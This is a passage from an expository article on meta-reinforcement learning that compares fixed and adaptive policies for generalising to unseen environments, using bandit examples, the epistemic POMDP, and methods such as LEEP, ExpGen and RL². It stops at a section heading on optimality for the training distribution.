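# Learned-to-learn policies and fixed trained policies: which generalise better to new environments?

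## What fixed and learned-to-learn policies are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the program has observed to its next action. A fixed policy stops changing when training ends, so it responds to a given observation in the same way whatever happened earlier. An adaptive policy keeps changing its behaviour as it gathers experience in its current environment. Researchers usually produce adaptive policies by meta-learning, or learning to learn, which means training a system on many tasks so that it learns a new one faster. The two kinds of policy may perform equally well in familiar environments but very differently in one that training did not include.

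### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or the angles of a robot's joints, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The return is the total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for a little less: $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return. In most of the research the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit drives another.

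*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a robot chef. Each kitchen has its own layout and appliances, and cooking in one kitchen is one task. Tasks usually share their observations and actions. They differ in the reward, the starting state, or the dynamics, which are the rules by which an action changes the environment. The training distribution is the set of tasks the agent practises on and how often each one comes up.

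### What the action depends on

A fixed policy computes the probability of each action from the present observation alone, $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$. An adaptive policy computes it from the whole history, $\pi(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, o_t)$. A closed drawer looks the same before and after a robot has checked it, but a robot with an adaptive policy can skip the drawer once it has found it empty. A policy that uses only the present state is called Markovian, and Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that being non-Markovian allows a policy to be adaptive. If the agent only ever faces one environment and can see its full state, a Markovian policy is enough to get the best possible return, because the history contains no further information the agent needs.

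Uncertainty about the environment changes that. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a toy case. The environment has a hidden setting, 0 or 1, and the agent has two actions, also 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the action differs from the setting and 0 if it matches, and the observation looks the same either way. Suppose the two settings are equally likely. A fixed policy that always picks action 1 wins every time in one environment and never in the other. One that tosses a coin wins half the time in both. No fixed policy can average better than half a point per step. An agent with a memory tries one action, sees the reward, and knows the setting from then on, so over $n$ steps it collects $n - \tfrac{1}{2}$ points on average against $n/2$. (This assumes that the setting stays put.)

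An agent can adapt to a new environment without changing its weights. A recurrent network feeds part of its internal state back into itself at the next step, and a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes a stretch of its earlier input as part of each new input. Either can therefore retain what it has found out about an environment. This is in-context adaptation. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$, where the weights $\theta$ stay constant in use and $C_t$ is the context, a record of experience of limited size. They add that conditioning on a prompt qualifies only if the record carries evidence from which the model can improve its later decisions. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws a similar line, excluding systems that take a goal as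 input but do not get better as the context grows.

*VLRLA* (2026) tests the role of memory in a policy that controls a robot from images and language on two manipulation tasks, adjusting a bottle and placing an empty cup. Success rose gradually as the record of earlier attempts grew, but stayed near zero when the record was blanked out. The blank-record result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network trained with a record might simply break without one. A better control gave the policy the record of its first episode over and over. Success improved once, when that record first became available, and then stayed flat because the policy received no new information.

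The word "context" means different things in different research literatures. Run and Ding use it for the agent's record of experience. Kirk and colleagues, like Biedenkapp, use it for the hidden settings of the environment, which the agent tries to work out from that record.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

What an agent learns depends on the environments it trains in. In an example from *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an agent trained in one maze learns the way through that maze, while an agent trained on mazes from a broad class learns a general strategy for exploring a maze it has not seen.

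Training of the broad sort has two loops. The outer loop is the slow one. It picks a task from the training distribution, lets the agent act there for several episodes (together, a trial), and adjusts the system so that trials like this one go better. The inner loop is the fast adaptation inside a trial, by which the agent gets from ignorance of the task to competence at it. Human engineers wrote the learning algorithm for the outer loop; the outer loop then produces the inner one, in whole or in part. Beck and colleagues state the objective roughly as

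$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)} \Big[ \sum_{k=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_k) \Big],$$

where $M$ is a task from the distribution $p(M)$, $G(\tau_k)$ is the return in episode $k$, $H$ is the number of episodes in a trial, and $\theta$ stands for everything the outer loop adjusts. The first $K$ episodes do not count. With $K$ above zero the agent can explore at no cost to its score, and the training rewards bolder exploration. With $K = 0$ every step counts from the start, as it would for a robot in a customer's kitchen. In the standard toy example the goal sits at an unknown point on a circle around the agent's starting position. A meta-trained agent finds it within a handful of episodes, while an ordinary algorithm that starts from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions. The outer loop pays for this in advance, since it needs far more data than ordinary training.

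Adaptation in the inner loop can live in three places:

- In memory, while the weights stay frozen, as in RL², a method that trains a recurrent network and carries its internal state from one episode of a trial to the next.
- In weights that a learned local rule changes during use, where "local" means that the change in each connection depends on the activity of the neurons it joins, as in the Hebbian rules of neuroscience.
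- In weights that change by gradient steps, the small corrections of ordinary training, either from a starting point that the outer loop chose because a few steps from it go a long way (the idea of a method known as MAML) or by an update rule that the outer loop itself learned.

The choice among these is also unsettled in current systems. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares a frozen baseline with language-model agents that adapt in their context, their weights or both.

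### Where the idea came from

Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), is an early statement of the idea of learning to learn. Schmidhuber argued that no small set of algorithms could capture learning, so a system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. The process of improving those strategies could itself be improved. The thesis's experiments produced no concrete case of a system reworking itself in this way, and Schmidhuber thought the computers of the time were far too weak to make one likely.

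Four years later Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier made a narrower and more practical proposal in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*. They gave adjustable parameters to the formula by which a connection between neurons changes, then used gradient descent or a genetic algorithm to search for good values. The formula used only local information and was the same in many neurons, so tuning a few parameters could change how a whole network learned.

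Thrun and Pratt's *Learning to Learn* (1998) is a book devoted to the subject. Jonathan Baxter's chapter, available online as *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020), formally defines a system as learning to learn if it can learn novel tasks after seeing enough examples of enough tasks. Baxter proved a bound on how many tasks and examples are enough. The bound assumes that the novel tasks come from the same source as the training tasks, a condition that also matters for later work.

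Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) then gave a working demonstration with ordinary training methods in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*. They observed that any recurrent network is potentially a learning machine, though a very inefficient one with random weights, and that gradient descent on those weights would make it a better one. They trained networks on long sequences of inputs, each sequence from a different function, and at every step also gave them the correct answer to the previous step. In one test the functions were the sixteen possible Boolean functions of two inputs (AND, OR, XOR and so on), with 256 examples in each sequence. With the weights fixed after training, the error jumped whenever the function changed, but the network learned the new function in about ten steps. Another network learned two-variable quadratic functions from about 30 examples each. Of the designs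 they tried, only the LSTM, a recurrent network with special cells for storing information over long periods, succeeded throughout.

They also examined how the networks worked internally. The Boolean network used four memory cells as a binary code for which of the sixteen functions it was facing, so its fast "learning" amounted to picking an entry from a short list it had learned in training. The quadratic network could not use such a list because its functions vary continuously, so it stored continuous values. But its test functions, too, came from the same family as its training functions. Such systems were called "fixed-weight learning" networks, but their fixed weights do not make them fixed policies. Most of the work that applies the idea to agents choosing actions dates from after 2016.

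### Three different opponents

An adaptive policy needs something to beat, and researchers use three rather different things that go loosely by the name "fixed".

The simplest kind of policy is memoryless and acts only on the current observation. If it was trained in a single environment, it may do very well there but poorly elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues report that policies trained this way often fail on slightly altered versions of the same environment, or even on random starting conditions not covered in training.

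A robust policy is a stronger baseline. Developers train it with domain randomisation, varying the simulator's physics or appearance so that the policy must cope with different conditions, such as slippery or sticky floors and heavy or light loads. If the policy can't tell which version of the simulator it is in, it has to settle on behaviour that works well on average, which Biedenkapp notes is often not the best behaviour in any particular version. Some developers train for the worst case instead, which limits severe failures but makes the policy very cautious and lowers its average performance further. Domain randomisation specifies the training tasks but not the network's architecture. A network with a memory, trained on the same randomised simulator, may learn to work out from its first few steps how slippery the floor is, which makes it an adaptive policy. A comparison with "domain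 randomisation" therefore means little unless we know whether the baseline had a memory.

The last alternative to a meta-learned policy is a multi-task policy that developers then fine-tune. They train one policy on many tasks at once and continue ordinary training when a new task arrives, so its weights are not fixed in use. It differs from a meta-learned policy because its original training takes no account of the later fine-tuning, and so does not favour weights that can be adjusted quickly. Before any fine-tuning, the policy depends on being told which task it faces, because multi-task training normally supplies a description of the task. Beck and colleagues point out that if the description is only an arbitrary label, the policy cannot interpret a label it has never met, whereas a meta-learner might still identify the task from experience.

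### How new is a new environment?

"Unseen environment" covers a wide span, and a policy that does well at one end of it may fail at the other.

- **Unseen levels of a known game.** Procgen, a set of arcade-style games, generates each level from a random seed. In the standard test an agent trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps, and the examiners then score it on the full range of levels. The game does not change.
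- **Changed parameters.** Friction, gravity, the length of a robot's limbs or the number of objects takes a new value. The value may fall between those in training (interpolation), or combine values that training included separately but never together (combinatorial interpolation), or go beyond them all (extrapolation).
- **New tasks.** The goal or the reward changes, and often the rules as well. The policy then needs some sign of what it should now do, from an instruction or from the rewards themselves.
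- **Tasks outside the training range.** The test tasks come from somewhere the training distribution does not reach, which is a severe distribution shift. Beck and colleagues warn that a handful of episodes may be too few here, and that adapting could take thousands.

These grades are not strictly ordered by how far they depart from training. An extreme value of friction lies outside the training range, while a new goal may fall well within it if training included enough similar goals. Researchers have also tested some grades more than others. Of the 55 benchmark environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state or layout, 29 vary the appearance, and only 20 vary the reward. Only 19 vary the dynamics, which are harder to change than layouts and colours.

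A zero-shot score measures performance on the first attempt at a new task, without any earlier data from it. A few-shot score measures performance after a few attempts, which are the $K$ free episodes in the objective above. Kirk and colleagues allow a policy to adapt within the single scored episode of a zero-shot test, so adaptive policies can still be tested this way, but they have less time to adapt. Researchers often also report the generalisation gap, which is the average return on training tasks minus the average return on test tasks. A small gap can be misleading, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly on both and has a gap of about zero.

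A fixed policy's expected score is the same on the tenth attempt as on the first. An adaptive policy spends early steps learning about its environment, so it may score lower at first and higher later. Which policy scores better can therefore depend on which attempt the experimenters score.

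## Why adapting should help in an unseen environment

A policy that keeps learning should do better in a new environment than a fixed one if four conditions hold. Training must leave the agent uncertain about the environment it will meet, and that environment must give informative feedback. The agent must have time to use the feedback and be able to recover from its early mistakes. The expectations it formed in training must also roughly fit the new environment. Any of these conditions can fail, and in a small gambling problem both the gain and the loss from adapting are easy to calculate.

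### Ten pulls on two arms

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers, or arms. Here, one arm pays a point with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The agent has ten pulls and doesn't know which arm is better. If it sticks to one arm, it earns an average of 9 points with the better arm and 1 with the worse, so 5 overall. Switching between arms without using the results does no better.

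A simple adaptive rule is "stay after a win, switch after a loss". The first pull is a guess and earns 0.5 on average. After that, the agent wins and stays with probability 0.9 if it was on the good arm, and loses and switches with probability 0.9 if it was on the bad arm. Either way, its next pull is on the good arm with probability 0.9. Each later pull therefore earns $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ on average, and the expected total is $0.5 + 9 \times 0.82 = 7.88$.

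This rule uses only the result of the last pull. A win on the left arm and a loss on the right arm are equally good evidence that the left arm is better. An agent that tallies all such evidence and picks the arm with more in its favour earns about 8.38, the most any policy can earn here. *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for a bandit with 20 pulls, where strategies that used only part of the feedback did worse than a running tally.

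Now suppose that the good arm is the same in every environment, so training can identify it. A fixed policy then earns 9.0, while the stay-or-switch rule earns 7.88, or 8.28 if it starts on the good arm. Adapting lowers the reward here because the rule leaves the good arm whenever that arm fails. If the designers are unsure which arm is good, and the left arm is the good one with probability $q$, always pulling left earns $1 + 8q$, while the stay-or-switch rule starting on the left earns $7.48 + 0.8q$. The two are equal at $q = 0.9$, so the fixed choice beats this particular rule only when the designers are more than 90% sure that the left arm is the good one.

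The best adaptive policy always does at least as well as the best fixed one, including in this example. A policy that can use its history can also ignore it, so the set of history-dependent policies includes every fixed policy. When the good arm never changes, the best history-dependent policy pulls that arm ten times and earns 9.0, the same as the best fixed policy.

A trained policy with memory can still do worse than one without, because training may not find the best policy. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, trained agents on 200 mazes from Procgen. An agent with a memory unit scored 9.5 on the training mazes and 5.4 on new ones, compared with 9.1 and 5.6 for an agent without it. In principle the memory could only help, but it brought no gain on new mazes, where the difference is within the noise.

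### Uncertainty where nothing is hidden

In many environments, unlike the bandit, nothing is hidden from the agent. A maze seen from above, for example, shows every wall and the goal. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent can still use its history in such environments, because it has trained on only a limited number of them.

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map that clearly marks their enclosure, or it can peek through the habitat windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Ordinary training teaches the robot to use the map, because it can learn to read the training zoos' maps perfectly. In new zoos it will misread some maps. If it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, peeking is the better strategy, even though it was worse in every training zoo. A robot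 that cannot reliably read the map is still uncertain where the otters are, even though the map shows their location.

They then tested the idea on a guessing game. The agent sees a small picture of a piece of clothing and must pick its type from ten options. It loses a point for each wrong guess and tries again on the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained an agent with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 10,000 pictures. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly the first time or repeated the same wrong label until the end. Two simple variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked by elimination, matched it on the training pictures and beat it on new ones. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, points out that even random guessing would eventually find the right label.

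Suppose the evidence makes a picture a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2, and an agent has up to 20 guesses. An agent that always answers "shirt" makes $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ wrong guesses on average. An agent with a memory says "shirt", then "coat" if that fails, and averages 0.2. Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent without a memory does best by guessing at random, choosing each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. Here that means saying "shirt" two times in three, for an average of 0.8 wrong guesses.

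The general version needs some notation. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the usual mathematical model of an environment, in which the present state and action fix the probabilities of what happens next. In a partially observed one, a POMDP, the agent sees only part of the state. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the agent experienced in training, and let $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$ be the probability, given that experience, that the true environment is $M$. In the guessing game each $M$ is one complete way of matching pictures to labels. The **epistemic POMDP** is then the following problem. At the start of each episode, chance draws one $M$ from $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$. The agent acts in that $M$ until the episode ends, and never learns directly which one it is in. The full state is the pair $(M, s)$, of which the agent observes only $s$, and

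$$T^{\text{po}}\big((M', s') \mid (M, s), a\big) = \delta(M' = M)\, T_M(s' \mid s, a), \qquad r^{\text{po}}\big((M, s), a\big) = r_M(s, a).$$

Here $T_M$ and $r_M$ are the dynamics and rewards of $M$. The $\delta$ term is 1 if $M' = M$ and 0 otherwise, so the environment stays the same throughout an episode.

Their Proposition 5.1 links this artificial problem to the real one. If the true environment is itself a draw from the agent's prior $P(M)$, the probabilities it held before training, then for any policy $\pi$

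$$J_{M^{\text{po}}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M)}\big[\, J_M(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D} \,\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return. A policy's average score in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected score in the unseen environment. The proof takes a couple of lines, since both sides are the same average over the same possibilities. The consequence matters more. The best policy for new environments is the best policy for a partially observed problem, and the best policy for such a problem generally uses memory. It is Bayes-optimal, meaning best on average given a stated probability for each possible environment. This explains why the robot can need its history even in a zoo with a perfect map.

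Uncertainty about the environment matters only if the possible environments call for different behaviour, and often they do not. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overlapping from non-overlapping variations. Changes of mass or gravity usually overlap, so a single memoryless policy can do well across them. A normal trackpad and one that scrolls the wrong way do not overlap, because they require opposite movements and an average of the two is useless. The paper's method, which infers the hidden setting from recent experience, beat domain randomisation by 58.1% on average in held-out settings, but the benchmark consisted largely of such reversals and swaps, which are about the most favourable conditions for adaptation.

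However, ignoring the uncertainty is safe only when overlap is nearly complete. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every possible environment and still do worse on average than acting at random. Suppose an action called "switch" earns 1 point in 99% of environments and loses 199 in the remaining 1%, while "stay" always earns nothing. Always switching is the best policy in 99% of environments, but it loses 1 point per step on average, while choosing between the two actions at random loses half a point.

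### Feedback, and having to go and look for it

Rewards are often available only during training. A robot in a stranger's kitchen, for example, doesn't receive a score after each movement, so an agent that learns from rewards alone would have nothing to learn from there.

An agent can also work out which setting it is in without rewards, as in the method of Benad and colleagues. Their method trains a network to predict how each action will change the state, and the last few movements and their results are enough to reveal, for example, that a motor now runs backwards. This works for any hidden property that affects what the agent sees. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) makes the general point that policies with memory can in principle cope with both hidden states and hidden changes in dynamics.

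Useful feedback may also be somewhere the agent has no immediate reason to go. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) compares planning methods on a task with two possible goals and a cue that reveals which is the right one. A planner that valued only reward never visited the cue and reached the right goal 44% of the time, close to chance. A planner that valued information visited the cue in every episode and got the best outcome 98% of the time. A third planner valued information but chose among fixed sequences of actions. It got the best outcome only 12% of the time, because what it learned was of little use once it had committed to its next actions.

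### Time, and mistakes the agent can recover from

If the guessing game allowed only one guess, memory would not help, and the best policy would name the most likely label, as in ordinary image classification. Adapting helps more when the agent has more steps left to use what it has learned.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out where the line falls in another two-armed bandit. One arm always pays zero. The other pays an average $\mu$ that changes from one episode to the next, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $-1$ and spread $\sigma_p$, and single pulls vary around $\mu$ with spread $\sigma_l$. The agent gets $T$ pulls in all. Its best plan is to try the uncertain arm $n$ times and then settle on whichever arm looks better, with

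$$n^\star = \arg\max_n \Big[ -n + \mathbb{E}\big[ (T - n)\, \mu \; p(\hat\mu > 0) \big] \Big],$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the agent's estimate after the trials. The first term is what the trials cost, one point each on average. The second is what the agent can expect to earn in the pulls that remain. For some values of $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$ the answer is zero trials, and the boundary is sharp. Not learning is best when the uncertain arm is almost never the better one (small $\sigma_p$). It is also best when single pulls are so noisy that the agent would run out of time before it had learned anything it could use (large $\sigma_l$). In that case adapting would pay if life were longer, and as $T$ grows the region where learning is best grows with it.

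The containment argument implies that the best history-dependent policy stops learning where learning does not help. Lange and Sprekeler found that meta-trained networks did roughly this, but training was unreliable close to the boundary where learning starts to help. They trained 1,000 networks from different random starting points on a problem where exploring was the better strategy, giving each a lifetime of 100 pulls, and a sizeable group never explored.

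For adapting to help, the penalty for mistakes must also be small enough. Another example from Ghosh and colleagues has three actions and two equally likely environments. "Stay" gives a reward of 0. "Switch 1" gives 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, and "switch 2" does the reverse. Without a memory, the agent does best by always staying, though staying is the best action in neither environment. With a memory, it can try "switch 1" once, for an average reward of −0.5, and then get 1 on every later step, so on average it is ahead by the second step. If the penalty is raised from 2 to a larger number $c$, the trial is worth making over ten steps only while $c$ is below 19. Above that, the best agent with a memory also always stays, so the memory doesn't help.

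The theory therefore recommends experimenting only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage, which assumes that the agent has some idea of the damage beforehand. Zisselman and colleagues warn that their own method, which explores when it is unsure, needs hedging at test time where a wrong action can lead to disaster. They suggest using a second set of networks to estimate how bad each action might be, but they did not build it.

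### Expectations that roughly fit

Proposition 5.1 assumes that the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior. This premise is the hardest to check for a new environment, and when it is false, an adaptive policy can fail in ways that a fixed policy cannot.

Suppose the two arms in the ten-pull example swap places after the fifth pull, which the agent has no reason to expect. An agent that keeps to one arm throughout still earns 5.0. The stay-or-switch rule adjusts quickly and earns 7.24. The agent that tallies all its evidence, which was optimal for the original problem, earns about 4.88 because it has by then built up evidence for what is now the bad arm. Although it has memory and good feedback, it does worse than a policy that learns nothing.

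Zisselman and colleagues found a similar problem in a trained agent. They gave the agent a memory but hid the walls and the goal of each maze, so that it saw only its own position. After training on 128 mazes, it succeeded in them about 85% of the time, but on new mazes it never did better than its initial random policy. It had learned to bump into walls until its movements revealed which of the 128 mazes it was in, and then to follow the route it had memorised. The agent was adapting, but in a way that works only in mazes it has trained on.

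But the fit need not be exact. Elimination in the guessing game still works when the probabilities are badly wrong, because a poor ordering of the labels adds a few guesses but leaves the right label on the list. It is hard for the agent to recover if the right label is missing. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the list matters in a toy task where a small network must output a given symbol three times in a row. Training used the symbols 0 and 1, and the test used 2. A network trained in the ordinary way memorised the two winning triplets and failed the test. A version that earned credit for trying triplets it had not yet ruled out passed. It learned faster when the designers narrowed the candidates to 000, 111 and 222, because the shorter list included the right answer for the test.

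### From the theory to working agents

Computing the epistemic POMDP exactly is out of the question for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues built an approximation, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It trains four policies, each on its own random resampling of the training levels, as stand-ins for four opinions about what the true environment might be. A penalty discourages each policy from straying far from the group. The group acts by

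$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \max_i \pi_i(a \mid s),$$

so it keeps any action that at least one member favours. Where the four agree it acts decisively, and where they disagree it becomes more random. None of the four has a memory, so LEEP hedges against uncertainty without ever reducing it. In the terms used here it is a fixed policy, if an unusually well-informed one about its own ignorance.

They compared LEEP with PPO, a standard training algorithm, on four Procgen games that are hard to generalise on. LEEP scored clearly higher on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. When trained on only 50 mazes, PPO ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it had started from, but LEEP did not. Zisselman and colleagues later ran all sixteen games and found that LEEP beat PPO on only three (Maze, Heist and BigFish) and scored lower on the other thirteen. On some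 of those, such as Miner and BossFight, LEEP hardly learned the training levels either, so poor generalisation isn't the main problem there. Part of the reason may be that LEEP divides its experience among four networks, although doubling the training did not solve the problem on Miner.

Their own method, ExpGen (Explore to Generalize), also consults a group but handles disagreement differently. It is based on an unexpected finding that a policy trained to visit as many different states as possible, ignoring reward, performed almost as well in new mazes as in old ones. Its generalisation gap was 1.7%, against 38.8% for a policy trained on reward. ExpGen therefore trains ten memoryless reward-seeking networks and one exploring network with a memory. If enough of the ten agree, the agent takes their action. If not, it explores for a few steps, which may bring it to a place where they do agree.

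ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, against 66% for LEEP and 56% for PPO, and 74% of new Heist levels. Purposeful exploration accounted for most of the gain, since a version that took random actions when its ten networks disagreed scored 6.2 on Maze, against 8.2 for the full method. ExpGen helped less in other games, and did worse than plain PPO on Plunder and Leaper. In five games the best setting required only one of the ten networks to "agree", which effectively switches exploration off. In many of these games the levels differ mainly in colour and background, so the useful skill is to ignore those differences.

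*When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) takes a similar approach with a different fallback. It measures a trained policy's uncertainty by running the network several times with random units switched off, and uses the result to decide when to get a plan from a small language model.

Why exploration should transfer so well is still partly a guess, but later work from the same laboratory makes it more precise. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) trained robots to copy human demonstrators, and hid part of the scene from some of the demonstrators so that they had to explore. They prove a bound on the copying policy's error on new tasks. One term of the bound grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated and $I$ measures how much the demonstrator knew about the particular task. This term is therefore smaller when demonstrators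 know less and have to show a more general method.

The effect was large on a real robot arm that had to fit pegs into holes. After training on a square and a star, the robot that had copied people who could see the hole's shape inserted a plus-shaped peg in 20% of attempts and an ellipse in 17%. The robot that had copied people who could not see it succeeded in 100% and 96%. Both networks had a memory and saw the whole scene, so the difference came from the behaviour they had learned. Hiding information from the demonstrators helps only up to a point, since heavy visual noise cut their success to 58% and the robot's performance fell too.

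Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to language models that reason step by step. They prove that an adaptive policy's expected return can exceed that of the best memoryless policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the shortest solution. Their proof uses a branching tree with the answer at one of its tips. A policy that cannot react to a failed attempt gets one guess among all the tips, while one that can backtrack eventually finds the answer. The measured gains in mathematics were much smaller. On a seven-billion-parameter model, their training method averaged 65.1% across four problem sets, against 63.5% for a standard method. One likely reason is that the policy in the tree learns at once whether a tip is the right one, whereas a model working on an exam problem gets no such signal and has to judge its own attempts.

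## Policies that adapt through memory

Ghosh and colleagues showed that the best policy for an unseen environment generally uses its history. But a network with a memory won't necessarily use it well. Zisselman and colleagues' agent, for example, used its memory to recognise mazes it had trained on. In November 2016 two groups published nearly the same method for training a network to learn through its memory. Duan, Schulman and colleagues gave the method its usual name in *RL²*, short for fast reinforcement learning through slow reinforcement learning. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues called it deep meta-reinforcement learning in *Learning to reinforcement learn*.

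### How RL² trains a network

RL² needs only a recurrent network and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The novelty lies in how it organises the training:

1. Draw a task at random from the training distribution, such as a maze with a target in an unknown place, and clear the network's memory.
2. Let the network act. At each step it receives the present observation, its own previous action, the reward for that action, and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
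3. When an episode ends, return the agent to the start of the same maze but leave its memory alone.
4. After a set number of episodes, which together make up a trial, clear the memory and draw a new task.
5. After a large batch of trials, adjust the weights to raise the total reward per trial.

Because the total reward covers the whole trial, a network that finds the target in the first episode and remembers where it is will earn more in the second. Training therefore favours weights that make the network search efficiently and store what it finds, even though exploring itself earns no reward. After training the weights stay fixed, so any improvement in a new task comes from memory alone. Wang and colleagues found that without the reward input, their networks scored no better than chance on bandits, since they could not tell which actions had worked.

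Duan and colleagues tested the method on mazes that the agent saw through a first-person camera. They trained it on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each, and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The average length of its successful routes fell from 52 steps in the first episode to 39 in the second, and from 180 to 152 in mazes larger than any in training. With up to five episodes, the routes got no shorter after the second, and the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs with different random starting points.

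### A learning rule that nobody wrote

The rule that a network carries out through its memory can be quite different from the algorithm that trained it. Wang and colleagues showed this with an eleven-armed bandit that lasts five pulls. One of the first ten arms, chosen at random for each episode, gives 5 points, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm gives at most 1, but the exact amount reveals which arm gives 5. An agent that tries the first ten arms one by one, and stays on the good arm if it finds it, earns 11 points on average. An agent that pulls the eleventh arm first earns only 0.55 points on average from that pull, against 1.4 for a random guess among the others, but then earns 5 on each of the remaining four, for an average total of 20.55. The trained network learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then go straight to the good one.

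In another test, the better arm changed often within some episodes and rarely within others, and the network could tell which kind of episode it was in only from its rewards. It lost less reward than several hand-designed methods. Wang and colleagues fitted a standard model of learning to its choices and found that the network revised its estimates faster in the episodes with frequent changes. Unlike the tallying agent in the ten-pull example, this network had trained on changing arms and learned to discount old evidence.

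Duan and colleagues compared RL² with the Gittins index, a classical method that computes a score for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest, on ordinary bandits where each arm's chance of giving a reward is a random number between 0 and 1. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² earned 83.5 points, the Gittins index 82.8 and random choice 49.9. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. To find out why RL² fell behind, they trained the same network to imitate recorded choices of the Gittins method, and it matched that method on new bandits. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but reinforcement learning in the outer loop had failed to find it.

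### What the memory comes to hold

Ortega and colleagues explain why this kind of training should produce something close to the Bayes-optimal agent. Their simplest example is about prediction. Take a coin whose chance of heads is a random number between 0 and 1, toss it ten times, and train a network to predict each toss before it happens. Then repeat with a new coin. The network never learns directly what a coin's bias is. Half of all first tosses come up heads. But coins that come up heads on the first toss are more likely to be biased towards heads, so two-thirds of the second tosses after a head are heads too. A network that predicts accurately must therefore answer two-thirds at that point. In general, after $t$ tosses with $h$ heads, the right answer is

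$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{h + 1}{t + 2},$$

which is also what Bayes' rule gives for a coin whose bias could equally well be anything. Nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network. The training sequences already occur in the proportions that the rule describes, so the network only has to fit them.

To make these predictions, the network has to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen, not their order. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states. The states formed a grid very like the one the theory predicts, with one point for each pair of counts. The same reasoning extends to agents that choose actions, but their training also has to discover good actions because no correct answers are available.

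Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, each lasting 20 steps. They chose tasks small enough that they could compute the Bayes-optimal answer. The trained networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones, and they earned almost the same reward on the bandits. Networks trained from different random starting points also converged on the same behaviour.

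They then tested whether the networks also worked like the Bayes-optimal agent internally. They trained a small network to translate each memory state of one agent into a memory state of the other, and checked whether the translated state led to the same output. Translating from the trained network to the Bayes-optimal agent worked very well, but the reverse was less accurate, probably because the trained network stores more than it needs. The optimal agent treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same, while the network may keep them apart. The internal evidence is also less clear for the bandits, because even untrained networks scored well on the similarity of memory states. A large random network tends to have a distinct memory state for every history, which makes translation easy.

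Mikulik and colleagues state two conditions for their result. The network must be able to represent the optimal policy, and training must reach it. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives the same conditions, and either may fail in harder problems. In the bandit with 50 arms, and for the networks that never explored in Lange and Sprekeler's experiment, the network could represent the optimal policy but training did not reach it.

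### Optimal only for the training distribution

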